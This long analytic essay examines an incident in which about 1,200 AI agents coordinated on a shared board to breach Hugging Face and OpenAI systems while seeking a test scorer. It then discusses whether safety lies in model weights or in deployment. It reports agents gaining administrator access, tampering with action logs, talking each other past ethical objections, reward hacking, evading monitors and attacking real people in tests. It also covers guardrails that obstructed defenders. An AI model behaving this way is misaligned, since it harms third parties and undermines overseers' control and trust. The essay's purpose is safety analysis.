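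OpenAI learned of all this late. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI wrote to the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they gained administrator access to a research cluster, where they could read 956 stored secrets. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and on 20 July it linked them to the Hugging Face break-in.

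### Did the group do more than one agent could?

OpenAI writes that pooling work and computing power amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Wijk and colleagues also think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones, even if it ran for a very long time.

The best example concerns the scorer, which runs only after an agent has submitted its answer and stopped, so a lone agent can never see it at work. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after their own runs had stopped. Most of these experiments failed, but one revealed the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. An experiment could ruin the volunteering agent's own task, and some agents needed persuading. One agent recruiting volunteers argued that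 the result would save hundreds of others.

Having the same weights seems to have helped the agents communicate. Their messages were so compressed that an outsider would struggle to follow them, yet other agents often understood them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, may share context without stating it. But this similarity also makes copies poor at covering one another's gaps.

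Nobody has compared the same agents on the same tasks with and without a board, or compared the group with a single agent given the group's whole budget. Wijk and colleagues say it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, so several days of collective work didn't raise their test scores.

Much of the coordination was poor. In one case an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none replied. Agents overwrote each other's files, ignored requests to pause, set off false alarms and then apologised for them. Several were confident but wrong about when their sandboxes would next reset. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without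 checking the signature. OpenAI's summary describes the group as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

Some agents found the board, described the attack as unethical in their reasoning and left. Others proposed emailing a dataset's owner for access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. But agents also persuaded each other to drop their objections. One noted that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead.

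*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts such failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents with compatible aims get in each other's way, as when they overwrote files. In conflict, their aims clash. The incident involved a little conflict too, since OpenAI mentions agents that took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, and it did by far the most damage here. The report also warns of "emergent agency", in which a group has goals or abilities that its members lack. The ability to observe the scorer is a modest example.

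### Where the accounts differ

The reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report mostly describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, though OpenAI's summary also discusses their concern with the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They used an AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. It classified the scorer as the main interest for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes METR and Redwood as saying that the agents could already generate every answer before the attack, which makes the search for solutions a less convincing explanation.

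The two reports also disagree about the records of agents' actions. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All the alterations were small and obvious tests, and OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, but neither report resolves the difference.

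OpenAI also contradicts itself on whether the attack worked. Its technical report says that the collective "successfully completed its objectives", while its summary says that the agents did not improve their scores. The first statement is true only of the intermediate goal of getting into Hugging Face.

Neither investigation was fully independent of the systems involved. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The researchers found several errors by the transcript-reading agents and worry that these agents exaggerated how well coordinated the attackers were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their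 conclusions except what they note.

### What caused it?

Some of the incident's causes were in the weights. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original, copied it and earned a high reward. Such probing and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication spread from exercises in which agents were supposed to collaborate.

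GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part, so more than one set of weights produced the behaviour. OpenAI has quarantined the internal model's weights. It is training newer models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

Other causes were in the system around the weights. The agents shared a service that didn't keep its users apart. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity. It also wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests, and it gave some agents far more computing time than its customers get. Agents that reasoned longer were more likely to end up on the board.

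OpenAI afterwards measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and system prompt that customers use. This is strong evidence that the system mattered, since the researchers changed what surrounded the model, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. Even with that reduction, some attempts can remain when many agents run at once. If 2 per cent of 30,000 agents would otherwise try to compromise infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 600 to six, and a single agent's discovery can reach all the others through a shared board.

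OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes more strictly and now requires reasoning to be monitored whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how effective the monitor is, because OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring techniques.

OpenAI was also at fault. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the service broke down a week later, the leaders who handled the incident didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered, and testing resumed within days. With better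 communication between its teams, OpenAI could have prevented the July attack without changing the model. It now expects staff to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it is clarifying who has the authority to pause one.

### One AI, 1,200 AIs or one collective?

Headlines about the incident called it an attack by "rogue AI", in the singular. But it's hard to say how many AIs there were:

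| What one counts | Number in the incident | What the number helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of weights | 2 | How likely the agents are to share a weakness |
| Instances that used the board | About 1,200 | How much they can do in a day, and how much there is to monitor |
| Collectives | 1, with unclear edges | What they can achieve together |
| Operators | 1 | Who can stop them and who is responsible |

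The philosopher David Chalmers takes up the same problem in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), asking whether a user's conversation partner is the model, a running instance of it, or something that exists only as long as the conversation. One difficulty with choosing the model is that it takes part in a huge number of conversations at once and may appear to hold contradictory beliefs in different ones. The agents on the board were similarly inconsistent. Some instances of the internal model attacked Hugging Face while others refused, so it would be odd to say that the model itself decided to attack.

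*The Pando Problem* (2025), by AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, compares the many running copies of a model to Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah. Pando looks like a forest of many thousands of trees, but its trees are genetically identical stems growing from one root system. Whether it counts as one organism or many depends on what one wants to know. Kulveit argues that people apply to AIs assumptions about individuals that come from humans, whose body, memory and personality normally form a unit, although in AIs these can be separate.

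The weights, the individual agents and the group did not always coincide in this case. The second coordinator had the first one's weights, task and notes, and used a variant of its name, but the two ran at the same time and sent each other messages. An agent could lose its recent memory when a sandbox reset, while the messages it had posted stayed on the board. By 19 July, many of the group's members were gone. That day, agents running on a third model, which had different weights and had not taken part in the attack, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

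The count therefore depends on the question, but the collective seems the most useful unit for estimating what such agents can do. It persists even if its members or the weights they run on change, as long as the messages and files remain. However, it is harder to test in advance than a model, because its abilities depend on how many agents join, what each one knows and which of them happen to find the board.

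### Could a group like this overpower its operators?

Arguments about AI takeover often involve a single machine that is much cleverer than people. Baum's risk formula, described earlier, likewise multiplies probabilities that depend on the capabilities of "the AI". If the relevant unit is a group, testing one agent can underestimate those capabilities, even if that agent is the best available. The internal model was comparable in scale to a commercial product, but it was unusually persistent, and an unusually large number of instances were working on the same problem.

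Running many copies also makes supervision harder. If a person needs ten minutes to check an hour of one agent's work, Anthropic's 720,000 agent-hours would take 120,000 hours of checking a day, or 15,000 people on eight-hour shifts. In practice, companies have to use AI for most of the checking, as Wijk and colleagues did. If the monitors run on the same weights as the agents, they may miss the same things or be open to the same persuasion.

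On the other hand, copies of a model don't automatically act together. These agents had the same weights and in many cases the same aim, and they still quarrelled, duplicated work and misunderstood their situation. Anyone who assumes that thousands of copies will carry out a shared plan has to explain how they would agree on it. But they may not need to agree on much. Over 90 per cent of the agents on the board joined an attack that none of them had planned when they arrived.

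The agents got past OpenAI's controls but didn't overpower OpenAI. They were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found that they aimed their deception at the automated scorer, not at people. They depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. The attack faded when many of the runs ended on 12 July, and OpenAI could shut the agents down once it understood what was happening. To overpower an operator, a group of agents would have to keep running after the operator tried to stop it, for example by taking control of the machines it runs on or by moving to others.

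Even without that kind of resistance, stopping every copy took more than a week. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything running on that family of models. Six days later they found another version still running.

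## Which dangers come with the weights, and which arise only in a deployment?

OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July 2026, though slowly, because they ran on computers it controlled. It could not have switched them off if the same weights had been running on someone else's machines. Some dangers clearly come with the weights wherever they are run, but people disagree about how many.

### Is safety a property of the model?

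The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that few dangers come with the weights, because whether an output does harm depends largely on the context, which the model often lacks. They made this case in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center featured in March 2024.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. Ordinary office emails do the same, and the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never receives. Making a model refuse to write phishing emails would therefore require making it refuse to write any emails.

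Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the argument more exact. If $x$ is the text of a request, then

$$\frac{P(\text{phisher}\mid x)}{P(\text{honest}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{phisher})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{phisher})}{P(x\mid\text{honest})}$$

If phishers and honest users are equally likely to send this request, the last fraction is 1, and the request gives no evidence of who sent it, however intelligent the model is. With one phisher among 10,000 users, refusing would turn away 9,999 honest people to stop one phisher.

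Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a model that writes only true sentences can still help a disinformation campaign, because the campaign can add the misleading context itself. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. Similarly, they note that a model can't detect whether an essay question is somebody's homework.

They make an exception for sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think it makes sense to study models when the harm comes from wrong answers, for example about elections. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. That limits the argument today, since an agent that attacks a company without being told to is closer to an accident than to misuse.

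They recommend putting most defences against misuse, such as email scanners, where attackers use a model's output. They would still test models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this testing, because developers have little reason to build the strongest attacks they can around their own products.

They also point out that a company hosting a model can detect misuse afterwards more easily than the model can prevent it, because an investigator sees the whole account. Suppose a phisher is only twice as likely as an honest user to send each of an account's requests. If the requests are independent, the formula multiplies the odds by $2^{20}$, or about a million, after 20 of them, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 105 to 1. But this works only while the company runs the model, because someone who has downloaded the weights has no account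 to investigate.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with a number of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but not with their title. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, that choosing between them takes care, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor already concede some of this in their exceptions, so the dispute is partly about how common those exceptions are. One clear advantage of refusals in the weights is that they still apply when a small firm deploys a model without adding safeguards.

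Safety engineers traditionally assess a system where it will operate, so a self-driving car's assessment covers road layout, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety and contrasts it with upstream safety, which describes most work on frontier models. Upstream researchers ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application.

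By 2026 both sides of the argument had supporters among organisations that build or test models. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls model alignment (training a model to behave as intended) "the primary lever", although it also monitors what the model does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes alignment as "only one measure" in Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, and insists on hardening the environment too. The two organisations work at both levels, as O'Keefe advises, but with different emphasis.

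### What changes when someone else has the file

A company that runs a chat product chooses one of the many systems that people could build on its model. Once other people have the weights, they can build others. An assessor must then estimate the maximum over systems, as defined earlier, instead of the performance of one product. That maximum includes harnesses that nobody has written yet, because the weights will still work in five years.

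When someone else obtains a model's weights, the classifiers, account records and power to ban users stay with the company. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests is part of the weights, but the new holder can train it away. In October 2026, AISI reported on leaving dangerous material out of the training data, a method meant to be harder to undo. In open-weight protein models, the method was effective and selective, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training.

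Once other people have copies of a model's weights, nobody can recall them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined its internal model's weights, which was worth doing only because nobody else had a copy.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a report in 2024 on how to prevent the theft of model weights. It called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because it thought a thief would get direct access to the results of all the spending on data, algorithms and computing. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct routes of attack. The RAND report estimates which of them are feasible for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded states, and defines five corresponding levels of security.

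At the time this was largely preparation for later models. Sella Nevo, another co-author, told VentureBeat that models might plausibly have significant national security importance "within two years". The concern no longer depends on a forecast, because by September 2026 OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its threshold for critical cyber capabilities. In tests, the model had broken out of a browser's protections and taken full control of a hardened operating system.

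A test that AISI published in December 2026 gives some idea of what someone who stole a model's weights would gain. Its Zero Energy range simulates the network of a well-protected company. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168.

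These results overstate what the models could do to a real company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thought better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve the results, so Sol's failures don't establish a limit on what it can do.

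AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. To turn this result into a real attack, someone using OpenAI's service would have to get past its safeguards and monitoring. Stealing the weights would remove that barrier, but the attacker would still have to get into the victim's network and avoid its security team.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, other people can get them without stealing them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares open and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January; its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October. AISI used its own tests to estimate the cybersecurity lag at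 four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

If open models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills in about March or April 2027. Developers might stop releasing their best weights before then, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models whose developers tune them for the tests. Still, an estimate in months is useful for thinking about theft. A criminal who can wait gains little by stealing a model, while a government that wants to attack this winter might gain a lot. A company's own safeguards can delay widespread misuse of a capability, but they can't prevent it for good if an open model soon has the same capability.

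Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much an open model adds to what attackers already have, which they call marginal risk. In 2024 they judged it low for finding software flaws automatically and substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. Their judgement about software flaws concerned much weaker models and needs redoing. Open weights can also help defenders. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with American frontier models, but the models' guardrails interfered, so it turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The guardrails apparently treated a defender like an attacker because both ask about attacks, as the phishing example predicts.

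### Do bad habits travel with the file too?

Training puts abilities into a model's weights, and it also gives the model dispositions, which are tendencies to act one way rather than another in a given situation. If the dispositions are in the weights too, they move with the file to a new harness.

The best way to check whether a danger comes with the weights is to change the weights and keep everything else the same. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues come close to this in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). They put OpenAI models into simulated cybersecurity exercises for AISI and counted how often each model attacked software outside the exercise without being asked to. The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. These figures are from Help Net Security's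 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which reports them more exactly.

The models ran in the same simulator with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, although GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. AISI had used Astra's early results to pick out the ten of its 100 scenarios in which Astra misbehaved most. If each scenario was run equally often, those ten could account for at most 10 percentage points of the 23-point gap, so most of the gap must come from the weights.

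It is less clear that the difference between Astra and Sol comes only from their dispositions. A model that tries to attack and fails looks better in these figures than one that succeeds, so Astra's greater skill may explain some of the difference. However, Astra also took the preliminary steps more often. AISI's main concern is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and attacked more freely as a result. The runs were also limited in length, so all the models might have completed more attacks with more time.

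OpenAI's tests rank the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely to take destructive actions in browsing and office work. The launch announcement portrayed Astra as far better behaved than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that the announcement left out independent findings that undercut this claim, although OpenAI's system card for Astra describes some of them.

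Both sets of results could be right. AISI built its scenarios around known failures. In them, the exercise is difficult, previous attempts have failed, and internet access happens to be available. Most coding tasks are nothing like that. Astra could therefore be safer than Sol in ordinary work and more dangerous in a hard exercise with internet access. Its dispositions come with the weights, but they are tendencies to respond to situations in certain ways, and the deployment determines which situations arise. A single score for how well a model behaves would not show this difference between situations.

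In July 2026, during an AISI cyber exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 unsanctioned events, of which two involved Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Willison notes that most of them came from Mythos 5. He found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the agents live internet access and turned off their cyber classifiers. Without internet access, none of the agents could have reached a real person. But the conditions alone don't explain why most of the events came from one model, unless Mythos 5 also did most of the runs.

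Järviniemi and colleagues then recreated the situation in a simulation with seven models. Six of them often continued the attack even in cases where, asked directly, they said it would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't attack at all, perhaps partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing it. So the weights made a large difference, but questioning the other six in a chat window would have given the wrong impression of how they act on a long task.

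### What a narrow deployment can prevent

Jeffrey Snover's essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives an extreme example of a system whose safety doesn't depend on its weights. The system looks at a photograph and can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Even if it contained the most dangerous model in the world, the worst it could do is mislabel a photograph.

More useful deployments lie between this and an agent with an open connection. It helps to separate the chance that an agent attempts something forbidden from the chance that the attempt has any effect:

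$$r = a(\theta,d)\times e(\theta,d)$$

Here $r$ is the rate of harmful actions per run, $a$ is the chance of an attempt, $e$ is the chance that an attempt takes effect, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $d$ for the deployment. Without tools, $e$ is zero for anything the model would have to do itself, whatever $a$ is. If an operator's permissions stopped 99 attempts in 100, and Astra attempted forbidden actions in 29.2 per cent of runs, as in AISI's scenarios, harmful actions would still take effect in about three of every 1,000 runs, compared with 0.6 in every 1,000 for Sol.

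A deployment can also lower $a$. AISI added one sentence to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", and reran the ten scenarios that had gone worst. Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs before the change and in 4 of 49 after it. This roughly sixfold reduction is slightly larger than the difference between Astra and Sol in the main test, though the two comparisons use different sets of scenarios.

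In these ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. No person was there to answer, and the harness always replied with an instruction to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs Astra treated this as permission. A person answering "no" would probably have prevented some of the attacks. But Astra also attacked without asking, and Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so the harness has to require approval, because an operator can't rely on the model to request it.

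The model may get around restrictions of this kind, which is why the weights appear in $e$ as well as in $a$. AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. A restriction that was enough for last year's model may not be enough for its replacement, even if the rest of the system is unchanged.

People who approve actions also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 per cent of harmful requests, and a determined agent tries again in a new form after each refusal. After 14 tries, the chance that one has got through is

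$$1-0.95^{14}\approx 51\%$$

The reviewer would do better to stop the run after the first serious refusal.

Ordinary permissions can also be too broad. Irregular set up a fictional company whose agents ran on standard commercial models and did routine jobs such as researching documents and managing backups. In some situations, the agents took offensive actions against the company's own systems. The company couldn't have removed all of their access, because they needed some of it to do their jobs.

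Finally, a chat product with no tools can still lead to physical harm if a user carries out what the model advises. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor answered the worry about biological weapons by pointing out that information is easy to find and that the laboratory work is hard. This was a good reply when models mostly repeated what was online, but it is weaker now that o3 has scored about twice as high as specialists on troubleshooting virology procedures, in the test described earlier, because troubleshooting is part of the laboratory work. Removing tools does not reduce this danger, but a developer can train the model to refuse, leave the knowledge out of the weights, or monitor the accounts of people who ask.

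### Goals written in plain text

If some of what steers an agent lies outside the weights, people may be able to read it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that this makes language agents safer than earlier kinds of AI. A reinforcement-learning system's goals are somewhere in its weights, where nobody can easily find them, whereas a language agent's goals, beliefs and plans are stored in its memory as ordinary sentences. An operator can read these sentences and change the agent's goal by rewriting one.

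A model could have goals of its own and quietly steer the agent towards them. On one view, it would have to work out from its prompts that it was running inside an agent, form a plan for manipulating that agent, and store the plan where it could find it again after the call ended. Since the weights don't change during use, it could store the plan only in the agent's memory, where people can read it.

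Critics questioned each step. A long prompt full of failed attempts and tool results makes it fairly obvious that the model is inside a loop. Developers may also train a model as an agent, which gives it experience of being one. The model may not have to store a plan either. If its dispositions lead it to the same plan whenever it reads the same notes, it can form the plan again in every call and leave nothing suspicious in the memory.

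The critics were right about the first step. Astra sometimes stated in its reasoning that the user's messages were automated. In another AISI experiment, a sandboxed OpenClaw agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Järviniemi and colleagues also came close to directly testing the main claim, although they had a different purpose. They made up to 16 edits to the written summary that Mythos 5 was working from, indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, and then let the model continue. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

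This partly supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. An explicit prohibition in plain text stopped most of the attacks, and adding one to the weights would have been harder. But the agent's written beliefs influenced its actions much less than their account would suggest. These beliefs included that the person was real, and training evidently led the model to discount this. Opus 5.5 didn't attack in the same kind of simulation, so the effect of a sentence depends on which weights process it.

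Readable text can also be misleading. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments that its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident, such reasoning would probably have kept Anthropic's monitor from flagging the behaviour. An agent's notes are valuable to an operator, but they don't always show what drives the agent's behaviour.

### Four dangers and where to look for them

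A simple way to tell whether a danger comes from the weights or the deployment is to imagine changing the deployment around the same weights, then installing different weights in the original deployment.

| Danger | Change only the deployment | Change only the weights | Unit to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The thief gets the same file | The thief gets a more or less capable model | The weights, and the security of whoever holds them |
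| Misuse through a chat product | Monitoring and bans stop more or less of it | Users get better or worse help, and more or fewer refusals | The deployed system |
| Unauthorised action by an agent | One sentence cut Astra's attacks from 52 to 8 per cent of runs | 29.2 per cent of runs with Astra, 6.3 with Sol | The agent: weights, harness and permissions together |
| Harm from interacting agents | Separating the agents prevents it | It may persist with other weights | All the agents and the channels between them |

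Theft is the clearest example of a danger that comes with the weights. The harm a thief can do depends on the best system anyone could build around the file, not on the product it came from. The likelihood of theft depends on the organisation holding the weights, since RAND's 38 routes of attack all involve somebody's computers, buildings or staff. In August 2026, while preparing for Astra, OpenAI tightened the protection of the weights and restricted the model's access to networks and tools, but only the tighter protection addresses theft.

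Misuse through a chat product is mainly a risk of the deployed system, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. The operator can see patterns across an account that no single call reveals. The weights still determine how much a malicious user could gain, so the operator needs stricter monitoring for a model that is good at virology than for one that isn't. If the user downloads the weights instead, the operator's safeguards no longer apply, and the assessor has to treat the case as if the weights had been stolen.

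The risk of an agent taking unauthorised action depends on both the weights and the deployment. AISI found large effects when it changed the weights and when it changed the deployment by adding a sentence. Testers can't learn from the model alone what instructions and permissions it will have, or from the permissions alone how hard the model will try to exceed them, so they should test the model and deployment together and retest when either changes.

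Harm from interacting agents requires the widest unit of analysis. Agents running on two sets of weights took part in the Hugging Face attack, and properly separating their sandboxes would have kept them from pooling their work. Agents can also cause trouble without breaking any rule. Suppose the kitchen wholesaler's agent orders 10 per cent more whenever a supplier's agent warns that stock is low, and the supplier's agent sends a warning whenever orders rise. After 20 rounds the order is 6.7 times its original size. Neither agent has done anything its owner would find strange, and the two firms would find the problem only by testing their agents together.

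## Which unit do developers, testers and laws assess?

Anthropic sells the same weights under two names. Claude Fable is for the general public, with classifiers that stop it from doing risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Any difference in risk between the two products must therefore come from the deployment.

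### One file, two products

Developers usually report their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

Most findings about dangerous abilities concern the model with its safeguards off. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups develop new biological weapons, although it didn't reach the company's threshold of replacing world-class specialists. Anthropic also thought that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to these abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Fable's classifiers would not restrict someone who had stolen the weights.

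Other findings concern the product. Because Fable 5 was generally released, Anthropic assessed two risks that hadn't applied to Mythos Preview, an earlier model with restricted access. The model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. These risks depend on who uses the model and for what. Anthropic thought several things limited them, including governments' caution in adopting technology, but admitted it can't monitor other organisations' use nearly as well as its own.

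The cybersecurity results cover both the model's capabilities and the safeguards used in deployment. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build an attack. It is scored on how many of 16 steps it completes, up to running arbitrary code. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 steps, compared with 5.56 for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of the 410 runs.

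On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 takes over when the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and published no separate scores for it. The inference is reasonable, but the classifiers took 27 turns on average to flag a run, so Fable 5, the stronger model, could have done some of the work by then. The result also depends on the interface, because Opus takes over automatically in the chat apps, but developers who connect their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a replacement model.

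Behaviour is harder to infer from the shared weights. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they are the same underlying model. The system card more accurately describes Fable 5's behaviour as generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's.

The phrase "without safeguards" can mean different things. The September card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive safeguards in others. The first description fits the version used in the cyber tests, and the second fits the product that vetted customers get. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version, which has different weights because it lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The card says that all the tests in its section on catastrophic risk used the final Mythos 5.1, but later says that several biology scores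 came from an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic considers that version representative, but a reader who saw only the summary would think the final model had produced those scores.

OpenAI also separates what a model can do from what customers can do with it. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating applies to the model, while access to its cyber abilities depends on the deployment. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, a small group of testers can use the full abilities, and OpenAI plans to offer looser safeguards to more users through a programme called Daybreak.

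A rating for the model remains useful if someone steals the weights or OpenAI changes the safeguards. But it can give the wrong idea of what an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber can do. It is also hard to compare with other companies' ratings, because each company defines its own levels. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, but this doesn't show that it is less capable than Astra.

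### What does a test before release cover?

A pre-release test covers a model in a particular harness, with particular tools, safeguards and limits on time or computing. In ExploitBench, for example, the model has up to 300 turns. Anthropic used the standard harness from the benchmark's creators. In half of the runs, the model was also prompted to keep trying whenever it stopped early, which raised Mythos 5's average from 10.44 to 10.75 steps.

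Some tests measure a model together with a monitor. In one, the model tries to complete a hidden task without the monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded against a monitor that used Opus 4.8 in 22 per cent of runs without extended reasoning and 13.9 per cent with it. Mythos Preview succeeded in 15 per cent of runs in both settings, against the weaker monitor used at the time. Anthropic concluded that the new model isn't significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was at undermining the oversight in place when it came out. That conclusion depends on the stronger monitor, so it may not apply to a customer who runs Mythos 5.1 with a weaker one.

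Tests can also include people, in which case a rating of "the model" is partly a rating of the person using it. When experts assessed how much Mythos 5.1 would help with chemical weapons, two rated it as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors.

Outside testers often have less time and information than the developer. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran three sets of tasks. Its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had earlier given 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and still couldn't establish an upper limit on that model's abilities.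 METR said it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds.

A reader needs at least the following details to know which system a test covered. The examples come from Anthropic's two cards.

| What a test report should state | Example | What the result doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| The version of the weights, including any special training | An earlier helpful-only Mythos 5.1 in some biology tests | Later updates and copies that others have fine-tuned |
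| Which safeguards were on | All off in ExploitBench | What a Fable customer can do |
| The harness, prompts and tools | The benchmark creators' standard harness | A better harness |
| The limits on time, turns and attempts | 300 turns and five runs per flaw in each setting for Mythos 5 | Someone with a much larger budget |
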